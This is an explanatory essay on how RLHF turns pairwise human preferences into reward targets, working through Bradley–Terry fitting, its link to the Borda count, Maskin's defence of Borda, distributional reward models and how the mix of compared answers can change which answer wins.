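# Turning pairwise preferences into reward targets: what each aggregation method favours and what it loses

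## From people's choices to a reward: the steps and the running example

In language model training, preference aggregation is the step that turns many people's judgements of a model's answers into a single target for the model. Usually, a person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers gather thousands of these choices, fit a scoring function to them, and train the model to give high-scoring answers more often. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and most people first saw its results in ChatGPT. When people disagree about which answer is better, some part of the procedure has to determine how much each person's choice counts. This is a voting problem, and social choice theory is the mathematical study of such problems.

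RLHF is only one stage in training a current model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the training that follows pretraining on bulk text into three parts: fine-tuning on sample answers, tuning on preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check. Voting is involved in the preference tuning.

### Collecting the choices

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, set the template for language models. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors. For each prompt, a contractor ranked four to nine answers from best to worst. The researchers then split each ranking into pairs (four answers give 6 pairs, nine give 36), dropped the ties, and recorded only which answer won each remaining pair. This stage used about 33,000 prompts.

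OpenAI asked the contractors to put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A recorded "preference" therefore reflects both the annotator's own view and their reading of OpenAI's instructions.

Many teams now let annotators mark how strongly they prefer one answer, on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle or an eight-point scale without one. Lambert notes that developers have commonly reduced these ratings to a plain win or loss before training. AI judges also supply some of the labels. Nobody outside the laboratories knows the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models, but the arithmetic for combining labels is the same for both.

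### The reward model

A reward model is a function that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. To build one, developers usually take a language model and replace the part that predicts the next word with a small layer that outputs a score. They train it on triples: a prompt x, the answer y⁺ that the annotator chose, and the answer y⁻ that the annotator rejected. For each triple the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

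loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Here r is the score, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The formula converts the chosen answer's lead in score into a predicted probability that a person would choose that answer, then assigns a penalty that grows as the probability falls. If the two scores are equal, the prediction is 50% and the penalty is 0.69. If the chosen answer leads by 2, the prediction is 88% and the penalty drops to 0.13. If it trails by 2, the penalty is 2.13.

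This way of turning scores into probabilities is the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives each item a hidden strength, and an item's chance of winning a comparison is its strength divided by the sum of both items' strengths. Only differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to every answer's score changes no prediction.

Now suppose that 60 out of 100 people choose answer y over answer z. No pair of scores brings the penalty to zero, because increasing y's lead lowers the penalty on the 60 choices for y but raises it on the 40 choices for z. The average penalty is smallest when the predicted probability of choosing y is exactly 60%, which requires a lead of about 0.41. So with two answers, the fitted gap matches the split. With three or more, each answer still has only one score, so the lead of y over w must equal the lead of y over z plus the lead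 of z over w, but people's choices need not follow this rule.

### From the reward to the model's behaviour

In the last step developers treat the language model as a policy, a rule that gives each possible answer to a prompt some probability. The policy produces answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts probability towards the answers that scored well. The reward is at best a stand-in for what people want, and a policy that chases it without restraint ends up exploiting its errors. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In the notation of Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of the field, training aims to

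maximise: average reward − (1/β) × KL(new policy ‖ old policy)

The KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler, measures how far the new policy has drifted: it is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the logarithm of new probability divided by old probability. A large β makes drifting cheap. (Many authors, Lambert among them, write β in front of the penalty, which turns its meaning upside down.)

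This objective has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. Fix a prompt, and write q(y) for the old probability of answer y and p(y) for the new one. Multiplying the objective by −β turns the task into minimising the average, under p, of

log( p(y) / q(y) ) − β r(y) = log( p(y) / [ q(y) exp(β r(y)) ] )

The expression in square brackets is almost a probability distribution. Divide it by its sum over all answers, Z, and it becomes one. What remains to minimise is the KL divergence between p and that distribution, minus log Z, and log Z does not depend on p. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when its two distributions coincide, so the best policy is

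p(y) = q(y) × exp(β r(y)) / Z

The new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times the exponential of β times its reward. The exponential can turn a small difference in reward into a large difference in probability. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* used a penalty weight of 0.02, which makes β equal to 50 in this notation. Suppose the old model gave two answers equally often and their rewards differ by 0.1. As a prediction about people, that gap means that only 52.5% would choose the better answer. At the optimum, however, it multiplies the ratio of the answers' probabilities by e⁵, about 148, so the new model gives the better answer 99.3% of the times it gives either one. Even if the old model gave the better answer once for every 99 times it gave the other, that share would be 60%.

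Real training stops short of this optimum, and OpenAI's final models were also trained with an extra term to preserve what they had learned from ordinary text, so these figures describe a limit and don't measure any actual model. The direction of the effect is still clear, and Halpern and colleagues point out that an aggregation error that looks minor in the reward can become large in the policy.

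Some developers skip the separate reward model. The best-known way to do this, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the policy directly on the pairs. Lambert's derivation shows that DPO fits the same Bradley–Terry loss, but replaces the reward with the scaled logarithm of the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one. Both approaches have a reward target, which is whatever developers train the model towards after combining people's preferences. The target is usually a score for each answer, but it can also be a distribution over answers.

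### Five annotators, three answers

A small case makes the combining visible. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, imagine five people who rank the colours red, green and blue. Put three answers to one prompt in place of the colours, call them A, B and C, and the rankings are these:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators 1 and 2 | A | C | B |
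| Annotators 3, 4 and 5 | B | A | C |

A full record of this kind, with every annotator's ranking of the answers, is called a preference profile. The rankings reflect how much each annotator values each answer, but the profile doesn't record these amounts, which economists call utilities. Annotator 3 would rank B above A whether they found B slightly better or much better.

Counting heads pair by pair turns the profile into a win-rate table. Each cell holds the share of annotators who prefer the answer at the left to the answer at the top:

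| | over A | over B | over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 40% | 100% |
| B | 60% | – | 60% |
| C | 0% | 40% | – |

The margin of one answer over another is the share who prefer the first minus the share who prefer the second. A has a margin of 100 points over C, while B has a margin of 20 points over each of its rivals. Keep only the sign of each margin, draw an arrow from the winner of each pair to the loser, and the result is the majority graph:

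```
        B
      ↙   ↘
    A  →   C
```

That makes four layers of information: utilities, rankings, the win-rate table and the majority graph. If annotators always choose the answer they prefer, each layer can be calculated simply from the one before, but in general an earlier layer can't be recovered from a later one. The example allows one exception. Because everyone prefers A to C, only one mix of rankings fits its win-rate table. Other tables fit several mixes. For instance, two annotators who rank the answers A, B, C and C, B, A produce a table with 50% in every cell, and so do two who rank them B, A, C and C, A, B. The majority graph uses the same arrow for a unanimous victory and a 60–40 victory.

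Most pipelines fit a scalar reward, one number per answer, to one of the two layers with the least information. Halpern and colleagues observe that most of the methods in their survey use only the pairwise win rates, and that many prominent projects first replace the votes on each pair with the majority's verdict, which leaves only the majority graph. In practice, a data set contains only a small sample of even the table of win rates, because each annotator sees a few pairs and no one sees most pairs of possible answers.

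B beats both A and C by majority. An answer that beats every other answer in this way is called a Condorcet winner. Three of the five annotators also rank B first. Yet a Bradley–Terry reward fitted to this table, with every pair weighted equally, gives A the highest score, because A's unanimous win over C outweighs its narrow loss to B. If β is large, the trained model will then answer A nearly every time, even though most people in the population like B best. Maura-Rivero and colleagues call this outcome counterintuitive and treat it as a reason to replace the method.

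### Noise, or disagreement

Whether the outcome is a mistake depends on what the 60% represents. Much of the technical literature assumes that there is a shared truth about which answer is better. *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (2025) typically assumes a ground-truth reward that "reflects the true underlying quality of the response", with human choices varying around it as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. Under this assumption, annotators judge quality imperfectly, and a split vote means that they found the two answers hard to tell apart.

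On this reading, A is a sensible choice. A 3–2 split is as close to a tie as five people can get, so the votes for B over A and between B and C are very weak evidence, while the 5–0 vote for A over C is much stronger. If A is clearly better than C, and B is about as good as C, then A is probably the best of the three, and the narrow vote for B over A looks like an accident of who was asked.

This is the right way to think about many prompts. A sum has a correct result and a program either runs or does not, so when annotators disagree about such things, at least one of them has made a mistake. More annotators, or more careful ones, will help. Often developers do not need annotators to vote at all. Lambert describes preference pairs that consist of one correct and one incorrect solution, labelled by an automatic check. Even for these prompts, averaging over more annotators does not remove errors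 that nearly all of them share, such as a tendency to favour longer answers.

On the other reading, the five annotators represent a population in which 40% actually hold the first ranking and 60% the second. Asking more people would then make the 60% figure more precise but would not resolve the disagreement, and there is no hidden quality for the reward to recover. The fitted reward still puts the answers in a single order, so fitting it amounts to choosing on behalf of people who want different things. Halpern and colleagues argue more generally that when annotators inherently disagree, reward modelling goes beyond statistical estimation and becomes a form of preference aggregation in which the trade-offs are made implicitly.

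Agreement rates alone cannot show whether annotators are making mistakes or hold different views. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which the researchers considered quite high. Two annotators would agree on about 73% of pairs if every pair had a right answer and each annotator independently found it 84% of the time. Two annotators picked at random would agree just as often if nobody made mistakes but, on every pair, 84% of people firmly held one view and 16% the other. Showing the same pair to the same person twice would separate the two cases, because convictions tend to be more stable than mistakes. A data set with one label per person per pair contains no such repeats.

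Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, split preference modelling into two problems: generalisation, which is extending a given set of preferences to new outputs, and aggregation, which is deciding how to combine preferences that conflict. They say RLHF research has dealt almost exclusively with generalisation. They find this reasonable as long as evaluators do not meaningfully disagree, but cite evidence that evaluators often do.

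### Where the likeness to an election ends

Voting theory was developed for elections, and reward modelling differs from an election in at least two ways that matter here. An election has a fixed, finite list of candidates, whereas a language model can produce an unlimited number of answers, and annotators see only the few that were sampled for them. Which answers get compared therefore depends partly on chance in the sampling or on the developer's decisions.

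An election also ends once it has a winner, or a few, whereas a reward model must score answers that nobody compared. Dai and Fleisig liken this to an election procedure that rates both the current candidates and any who might appear later. They infer that some classic requirements on voting rules, such as that an option most voters rank first should win, don't clearly carry over to this setting, because choosing a single winner is no longer the main objective. That seems right for the reward model alone, but it is less convincing for the whole pipeline, since with β at 50 a small lead in reward comes close to making one answer the winner on its prompt.

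Suppose the trained model gives a fourth answer, D, to the prompt in the example. None of the five annotators has seen D, but the reward model will still score it, because a single function with shared parameters produces all the scores. D's score therefore depends on how the five choices among A, B and C changed those parameters.

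## The Bradley–Terry fit and the Borda count

Shared parameters make the Bradley–Terry fit hard to analyse, so it helps to start with an ideal case in which each answer to a prompt has its own free score and developers know the true win rate for every pair. The only remaining task is to combine people's opinions. In this case, the fit ranks the answers in the same order as the Borda count, a voting method that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the 18th century.

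### What the model assumes

The Bradley–Terry formula assumes that each answer has one hidden score, the same for everybody, and that only the gap between two scores affects how often people choose one answer over the other. One can derive the formula by supposing that an annotator's impression of an answer is its hidden score plus random noise, and that the annotator picks whichever answer makes the better impression. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, which is a lopsided bell curve, the probability of choosing an answer is exactly a logistic function of the gap in scores.

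Under these assumptions, the odds of y beating z are e raised to the power of y's score minus z's. Score differences add, so the odds of A beating C must equal the odds of A beating B times the odds of B beating C. Among the five annotators, the odds of A over B are 2 to 3 and the odds of B over C are 3 to 2. Their product is 1, so under the model half of all people should prefer A to C, but all five annotators do. No set of scores reproduces this table, so the fitted scores only approximate it.

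### Why the fitted order is the Borda order

An answer's Borda score is its average win rate against answers drawn from the comparison distribution, the distribution that supplies the answers shown to annotators. For now, let every pair be equally common. In an election with three candidates, the Borda count gives 2 points for each first place, 1 for each second place and none for a third. A candidate's points on one ballot are simply the number of candidates ranked below it, so the points total counts pairwise wins. By this count Maura-Rivero and colleagues give A 7 points, B 6 and C 2. Dividing by the five annotators gives 1.4, 1.2 and 0.4, which are the sums of the rows in the win-rate table. (Dividing again by the two opponents gives average win rates of 70%, 60% and 20%. The order is the same.)

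To see why the fit produces this order, start with a single pair. Write P for the share of people who prefer y to z, and t for the gap r(y) − r(z). The average loss on the pair is

−P log σ(t) − (1 − P) log σ(−t)

The slope of log σ(t) is 1 − σ(t), and the slope of log σ(−t) is −σ(t). The slope of the loss is therefore

−P (1 − σ(t)) + (1 − P) σ(t) = σ(t) − P

This is just the predicted win rate minus the observed one. The cancellation happens only with the logistic function, and other noise curves leave an extra weight on each pair.

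Now add up the slopes for all the pairs that include y. At the minimum, a small change in r(y) cannot reduce the loss, so the sum must be zero:

Σ σ( r(y) − r(z) ) = Σ P(y over z), summing over every other answer z

Each answer's predicted wins equal its observed wins in total, although the prediction for any single pair may be wrong.

It remains to show that more wins mean a higher reward. Add ½ to both sides, which is σ(0), the predicted win rate of y against itself. The left side is now F(r(y)), where

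F(t) = Σ σ( t − r(z) ), summing over all answers z, including y

F is the same strictly increasing function for every answer, so one answer has a larger F(r(y)) than another exactly when it has a higher reward. F(r(y)) also equals y's observed wins plus ½, so ranking answers by reward gives the same order as ranking them by Borda score.

The loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, so a point with zero slope is a minimum. The proof needs a finite minimum to exist. If an answer lost every comparison, lowering its score would always reduce the loss, so the score would fall without limit. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, add a small penalty on squared scores to prevent this, and prove that the scores still rank the answers in Borda order. The running example needs no penalty. C never beats A, but C sometimes beats B and B sometimes beats A, which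 keeps every gap between scores finite.

Halpern and colleagues trace the history of this result. The equation setting predicted wins equal to observed wins appears in a 1929 paper on scoring tournaments by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry found it independently in 1952, as did Lester Ford in 1957, and two later authors restated it. All of them assumed that the Bradley–Terry model had generated the results. Anderson and colleagues dropped that assumption in 2009, in a comparison of Zermelo's method with Borda voting, and Siththaranjan and colleagues applied the result to RLHF. The proof above uses only the observed win rates, so it holds even when people disagree in ways that the model cannot describe.

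### The example in numbers

Only gaps between rewards matter, so set C's reward to 0. Solving the equations numerically gives A a reward of 1.55 and B a reward of 1.24. These rewards imply the following win rates:

| | Observed | Predicted by the fit |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 40% | 58% |
| A over C | 100% | 82% |
| B over C | 60% | 78% |

All three predictions are off by 17.6 percentage points. The fit overstates A's wins against B and understates A's wins against C by the same amount, so the errors cancel and A's total is still correct at 1.4. B's and C's totals are correct for the same reason. But the fit predicts that A beats B more than half the time, when A actually wins less than half.

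Suppose the old model gave the three answers equally often. The formula for the best policy then gives these shares:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| β = 10 | 95.5% | 4.5% | about 1 in 5 million |

The new model still gives B, the majority's favourite, more than a third of the time at β = 1 but almost never at β = 10, even though the people and their opinions are the same in both rows.

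### What the averages leave out

A win-rate table for three answers holds three independent numbers, which a Bradley–Terry fit reduces to two score differences. For ten answers, the fit reduces 45 numbers to nine. It uses each head-to-head result only as part of an average.

The fitted rewards alone don't show whether most people prefer A to B or B to A. In a different group of five, three people rank the answers A, B, C, one ranks them B, A, C, and one ranks them C, B, A. A beats B by 3 to 2 and C by 4 to 1, which makes A the Condorcet winner. B beats C by 4 to 1. The totals are again 1.4, 1.2 and 0.4, so the fitted rewards are identical to those of the original group, where B was the Condorcet winner.

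### Direct preference optimisation

DPO does not train a separate reward model, but it still averages preferences because it minimises the same Bradley–Terry loss, with (1/β) × log( p(y) / q(y) ) in place of r(y). For any set of scores, there is a policy that gives this expression the same gaps, so searching over all policies is equivalent to searching over all sets of free scores and leads to the same minimum. In the example, an ideal DPO run with β = 1 would end at 51%, 38% and 11%, just like the two-stage method.

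With DPO, answers with higher Borda scores have larger ratios of new to old probability. These ratios are not proportional to the scores, although a textbook chapter, Stanford's *Aggregation*, says they are. A's Borda total is 3.5 times C's, but its probability ratio is 4.7 times C's at β = 1 and about five million times C's at β = 10. For free scores, the link to Borda holds even if the Bradley–Terry model is misspecified, because the proof doesn't rely on the model being right. The chapter's caution that the link breaks down in that case is therefore too pessimistic, but it correctly warns that the result depends on which pairs annotators see.

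### Broad acceptability, or blandness

The main complaint about the Borda order is that it can rank a Condorcet winner below another answer. Maura-Rivero and colleagues add that the result depends on an answer that should be irrelevant. If annotators had only A and B to choose from, the fit would favour B by 60% to 40%. Adding C puts A on top, although nobody ranks C first and all five people prefer A to C.

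A Condorcet winner never comes last, though it may not come first. It wins more than half the votes against every rival, so its average win rate is above 50%, while the average over all answers is exactly 50%.

A second complaint, which Halpern and colleagues report as the classic criticism of Borda, is that an answer moderately acceptable to everyone can beat a distinctive one, which gives bland answers an advantage. In a made-up example, 100 people rank four reviews of a poem. From best to worst, 55 of them rank the reviews blunt, polite, gushing, one-line, and the other 45 rank them gushing, polite, one-line, blunt. The polite review wins with an average win rate of 67%, ahead of the gushing one at 63%, the blunt one at 55% and the one-line one at 15%, although it is nobody's favourite and a majority prefer the blunt one.

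But the same example also supports Borda. The blunt review is the worst of the four for 45 people, while the polite one is second best for everybody. If one model has to answer them all, there are good reasons to choose the polite review. In the running example, A is first or second for all five annotators, while B is last for two of them. A developer who wants to avoid answers that a large minority can't stand has a reason to prefer A, but one who thinks the majority should get its way does not. Neither the proof nor more data can settle which developer is right.

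Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda's method can also reward people for misreporting their preferences, which is a weakness whether or not one likes compromises. Suppose two of the three annotators who favour B claim to rank A last, below C. A's points fall from 7 to 5, C's rise to 4, and B wins with 6. A paid contractor who sees a few isolated pairs has little reason or opportunity to do this, but an organised group of users who rate a chatbot's answers might have both.

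### Maskin's defence

Eric Maskin's *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (2024) presents the most developed argument for Borda's method. It starts from Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that with three or more alternatives, no method of combining individual rankings into a collective one can meet four conditions at once. The method must work for every possible set of individual rankings, respect unanimous preferences, have no dictator, and satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the collective order of x and y to depend only on how each person orders x and y.

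The usual reason for requiring independence is to prevent spoilers. If only first choices count, a candidate with no chance of winning can draw votes from a similar candidate and cause a third to win. Maskin argues that Arrow's condition is stricter than this purpose requires, and that it rules out any sensitivity to strength of preference. He proposes a weaker version in which the collective order of x and y may also depend on how many alternatives each person places between them.

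In the running example, annotators 1 and 2 rank the answers A, C, B. If they moved C to the bottom, B would overtake A and win by 8 points to 7, even though nobody's opinion about A and B had changed. Arrow's condition forbids this reversal, but Maskin's permits it because C is no longer ranked between A and B, where its position suggested that these two annotators liked A much better than B. Maskin uses nearly the same example, with groups of 45% and 55%.

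Maskin proves that Borda's is the only method that satisfies the weaker independence condition together with these requirements:

- Unrestricted domain: the method works for every possible profile.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference who holds which ranking.
- Neutrality: if the alternatives swap names, they swap places in the result.
- Positive responsiveness: if some people switch from y to x, x does not fall behind y, and a tie between them becomes a win for x.
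- Ranking consistency: if separate groups all arrive at the same collective ranking, without ties, then its top alternative is also on top for the groups combined.
- Continuity: the result does not jump at the boundary between a win for x and a win for y.

Most voting methods meet all of these, so it is mainly the weaker independence condition that singles out Borda, though that condition is not enough by itself. *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (Gendler, 2024) studies other methods that satisfy it, and Maskin describes one that Gendler devised for three alternatives, which meets every requirement except ranking consistency. Maskin's proof assumes a continuum of voters. *Borda rule and Arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) extends the result to finite groups by adding a requirement that the method not react too strongly to small changes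 in people's preferences.

The premise most open to dispute is that rankings carry information about strength of preference. Maskin's argument for it assumes exchangeability, which means that an observer has no reason to expect one alternative to be more valuable than another, so swapping their names would change none of the observer's probabilities. Suppose a person's utilities for x, y and z are, in some order, r, t and s, where r > t > s. If z ranks between x and y, the gap between x and y is r − s. Otherwise the gap is r − t or t − s, both of which are smaller. Exchangeability makes the same three numbers equally likely in every order, so on average a person's preference between x and y is stronger when z ranks between them.

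Developers can read a language model's answers and see when C is only a slightly clumsier version of A. In that case, C's place between A and B is almost no evidence of how much annotators 1 and 2 dislike B. Maskin's reply to this objection is that people choose a voting method before they know what it will be used for, when all alternatives look alike. This fairly describes a developer who picks one loss function for millions of prompts. But it justifies inferring strength of preference from rank only on average, and a developer who can measure how similar two answers are has no need to ignore that similarity.

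I think the more serious problem is a numerical one.

Exchangeability shows that the gap between two alternatives is larger when another lies between them, but not how much larger. Borda's method fixes the amount by counting one two-place preference as equal to two one-place preferences. Maskin notes that none of his requirements mentions such comparisons between people and that they follow from the requirements jointly. His proof uses three equal groups with the rankings x, y, z, then z, x, y, then y, z, x. Renaming x as y, y as z and z as x only shuffles the groups, so anonymity and neutrality force a three-way tie. Two of the groups place x one step above y and the third places y two steps above x, so the tie requires two single steps to balance one double step. The factor of two comes from this symmetry, not from any measurement of how strongly people feel.

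Whether the factor gives good results depends on how people's utilities are spread. Suppose that all five annotators' utilities come from the same distribution. If the model gives A instead of B, annotators 1 and 2 each gain the distance from last place to first, while the other three each lose the distance from first place to second. A is better in total if the average drop from first to second is less than two-thirds of the average drop from first to last. If utilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the first drop is half the second on average, and Borda's choice of A is right. If people typically love one answer and find the other two about equally mediocre, the first drop is more than two-thirds of the second, and B would have been better. Both cases satisfy exchangeability. Maskin's theorem is therefore a good reason for developers to choose Borda if they have only rankings and know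 nothing about the answers, but a weaker one if they know more.

### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model. Disagreement between annotators is one case, since the reward model's input doesn't include who made each choice. Others include choices that depend on the day of the week, passing lapses of judgement, and data sets that mix labels for different objectives.

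Hidden context is sometimes harmless. If people's departures from an answer's average utility are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, the fit ranks the answers by average utility, under mild conditions. The ranking can go wrong when some answers divide people more than others. In one of their examples, a company trains a chatbot to help school students with university admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from low-income families. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less often, which is slightly more convenient for the majority but seriously harms the students who need the money. This problem is not specific to Borda's method. With only two options, to mention the grant or leave it out, the method is equivalent to majority voting, and any other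 method that uses only votes and treats both options alike would produce the same result.

Another of their examples does count against Borda in particular. One answer has utility 10 for 60% of people and 0 for the rest. A second has utility 3 for 90% of people and 1 for the other 10%, all of whom get nothing from the first. A third has utility 2 for everyone. The average utilities are 6, 2.8 and 2. Majorities agree with this order on every pair, since 60% prefer the first answer to each of the others and 90% prefer the second to the third. But the Borda totals are 1.2, 1.3 and 0.5, so the fit ranks the second answer first, against both the majority and the average.

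A Borda score is an average of percentiles. An answer's percentile for one person is the share of answers that the person likes less, counting ties as half, and the score averages this over people. An answer can get the same percentile whether a person adores it or only just prefers it to the rest. This hurts the low-income students, who care a great deal. It also keeps a small group with extreme tastes from dictating the result, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to such a group could be dangerous.

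### Rewards with a spread

Their remedy, distributional preference learning, replaces an answer's single score with a distribution of scores. One version predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each answer, and the predicted chance that y beats z is

Φ( (μ(y) − μ(z)) / √( s(y)² + s(z)² ) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, another S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The other version spreads each answer's probability over ten fixed levels of utility. In both, a wide spread is meant to flag an answer on which hidden context has a large effect. More data does not make that spread disappear, because it represents disagreement and not a shortage of evidence.

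The researchers tested the idea in 2023 on a public Anthropic data set of paired chatbot answers, some labelled for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. At first the reward models could infer the standard from the prompt, because most harmlessness prompts were attempts to provoke bad behaviour. To hide the standard, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. When GPT-3.5 applied the same standard as the original annotators, its labels matched theirs 63% of the time. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, as the reward model.

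For the main test, they collected 187 pairs of answers, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. They also measured how often each reward model agreed with human judgements of helpfulness on other prompts. The cautious versions in the table rank answers by the 1st percentile of their distributions instead of the mean.

| Reward model | Labels | Scored the harmful answer higher | Helpfulness accuracy |
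|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread | both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, cautious | both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten levels | both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten levels, cautious | both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distributions reflected the mixture of standards. In the version with a mean and a spread, the answers accounted for 89% of the variation in utility on the helpfulness labels and 77% on the harmlessness labels, but only 53% on the two combined. Modelling the spread reduced the errors only when combined with the cautious ranking. Without that ranking, both distributional models favoured the harmful answer more often than the standard model did. With it, the ten-level model made errors on 25 pairs, compared with 47 for the standard model, but its helpfulness accuracy was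 two points lower.

This is decent evidence that a reward model can detect disagreement without being told its source. It is weaker evidence for the remedy, because the researchers engineered the conflict themselves and scored ready-made answers without training a chatbot on the new rewards. The cautious ranking is also a voting rule, and it comes close to giving a veto to whoever dislikes an answer most. That works well when the objection is that an answer helps someone commit a crime, but the same rule would push down an accurate answer about vaccines if a minority objected to it.

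Later work has explored other ways to keep disagreement in the reward. Halpern and colleagues describe reward models that represent differing preferences directly, separate rewards for different groups of annotators, and rewards adapted to individual users. In 2025, four of them proposed fitting a small set of reward functions whose combined choices match the observed win rates. In the running example, two functions would be enough: one ranking the answers A, C, B, weighted 40%, and one ranking them B, A, C, weighted 60%. Together they reproduce the whole win-rate table, including the 60% who prefer B to A. No single Bradley–Terry reward can reproduce the whole table. Somebody must still decide which function the model should follow when it answers.

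## How the choice of comparisons changes the winner

A's lead over B in the Borda count depends on the assumption that A, B and C appear equally often in comparisons. In practice, a language model usually writes the answers that annotators compare, and it may write some far more often than others. An answer's Borda score is an average over the opponents it is compared with, so a different mix of opponents gives a different score even if no annotator changes their mind.

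### A threshold at 20%

Suppose that both answers in each comparison come independently from the same pool, in which A, B and C have shares a, b and g. If the same answer comes up twice, count half a win. The rows of the win-rate table then give

Borda(A) = 0.5a + 0.4b + g

Borda(B) = 0.6a + 0.5b + 0.6g

Against an opponent that is A or B, A's win rate is 0.1 lower than B's. Against C, it is 0.4 higher. Because a + b = 1 − g,

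Borda(A) − Borda(B) = 0.4g − 0.1(1 − g) = 0.5g − 0.1

C gets the lowest reward in every mixture, but its share of the pool determines whether A or B gets the highest. A does if C makes up more than 20% of the pool, and B does if C makes up less. How the rest of the pool is split between A and B makes no difference.

A Bradley–Terry fit with a separate, unconstrained score for each option ranks the options in the same order as Borda, because its loss weights each pair by how often it occurs. Halpern and colleagues state this equivalence for any comparison distribution.

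The mix of opponents would not matter if the Bradley–Terry model described the population correctly. One set of scores would then match every pair's win rate exactly, and those scores would minimise the loss however often each pair occurred. The threshold exists only because no set of scores reproduces the five annotators' table. Developers with plenty of data can easily check for this kind of mismatch by giving some comparisons more weight, refitting the model, and seeing whether the order of the answers changes. If it does, the data contain a pattern of preferences that the model can't represent.

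### Near-duplicates

A near-duplicate is an answer that says almost the same as another. Voting theory calls it an approximate clone. Take a pool with four versions of A, four of B and one of C, then add three paraphrases of C that annotators treat exactly like the original. The average win rates become:

| Pool | C's share | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 A, 4 B, 1 C | 11% | 51.1% | 55.6% | 23.3% |
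| 4 A, 4 B, 4 C | 33% | 63.3% | 56.7% | 30.0% |

B wins in the first pool and A in the second, and the trained model exaggerates the difference. If the old model gave A and B equally often and β is 10, a model trained on the fit to the first pool gives B about 86% of the time. The second pool has equal shares of the three answers, so a model trained on that fit gives A 95.5% of the time, as before.

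Adding copies of an answer helps whichever answers beat it by the widest margins and can hurt the copied answer. Adding nine more paraphrases of A to the second pool would reduce C's share to 4 in 21, or 19%, and B would win again. A developer who sampled many versions of A because it looked promising could therefore cause A to lose.

Halpern and colleagues argue that near-duplicates arise naturally in generated text. A model tends to put most of its probability on a few kinds of answer, each of which can be worded in many ways, and the number of wordings that reach the annotators reflects sampling and filtering as much as anyone's preferences. Someone who can add answers to the pool could also add near-duplicates deliberately, changing the result without influencing the annotators.

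### Pairs compared unequally often

So far, the shares of two answers have determined how often they are compared. This no longer holds if developers request extra labels for certain pairs or merge data sets collected for different purposes. Each answer is then compared with its own mix of other answers, so no single comparison distribution describes the data, and the fitted order need not be a Borda order.

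In the running example, write n(AB) for the number of comparisons between A and B, and likewise for the other pairs. Suppose the fit puts A and B level, both t above C. Setting the slopes of the loss to zero gives

0.1 × n(AB) = n(AC) × (1 − σ(t)) for A

0.1 × n(AB) = n(BC) × (σ(t) − 0.6) for B

Dividing the first equation by n(AC) and the second by n(BC), then adding them, eliminates t. A and B tie when

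n(AB)/n(AC) + n(AB)/n(BC) = 4

and B leads when the sum is larger. If A and B meet more than twice as often as each of them meets C, B wins. Extra labels on the contest between the two front-runners are enough to reverse the result, even if they come out 60–40 like the earlier ones.

Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia (2020), in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, examine what happens when a fit of this kind replaces a voting rule. One requirement they test is that if two data sets both put one answer above another, the merged data set should too. Their counterexample uses three answers, here called X, Y and Z:

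| | First data set | Second data set | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| X against Z | 6–4 | 6–4 | 12–8 |
| Z against Y | 100–1 | – | 100–1 |
| Y against X | – | 100–1 | 100–1 |

In each data set alone, the Bradley–Terry fit puts X ahead of Z by 0.41, which matches the 60–40 split exactly. In the merged data, it puts Z ahead of X by about 3.9. The model then predicts that X beats Z only 2% of the time, although X won 60% of their comparisons. Noothigattu and colleagues consider this behaviour sensible, because about 200 nearly unanimous comparisons support the order Z, Y, X and only a weak tendency opposes it. But a developer who checked each data set before merging would not have expected it. Bradley–Terry can't produce this reversal if each data set compares every pair equally often, because it then ranks answers by total wins, and an answer with more wins in both data sets also has more in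 the merged one.

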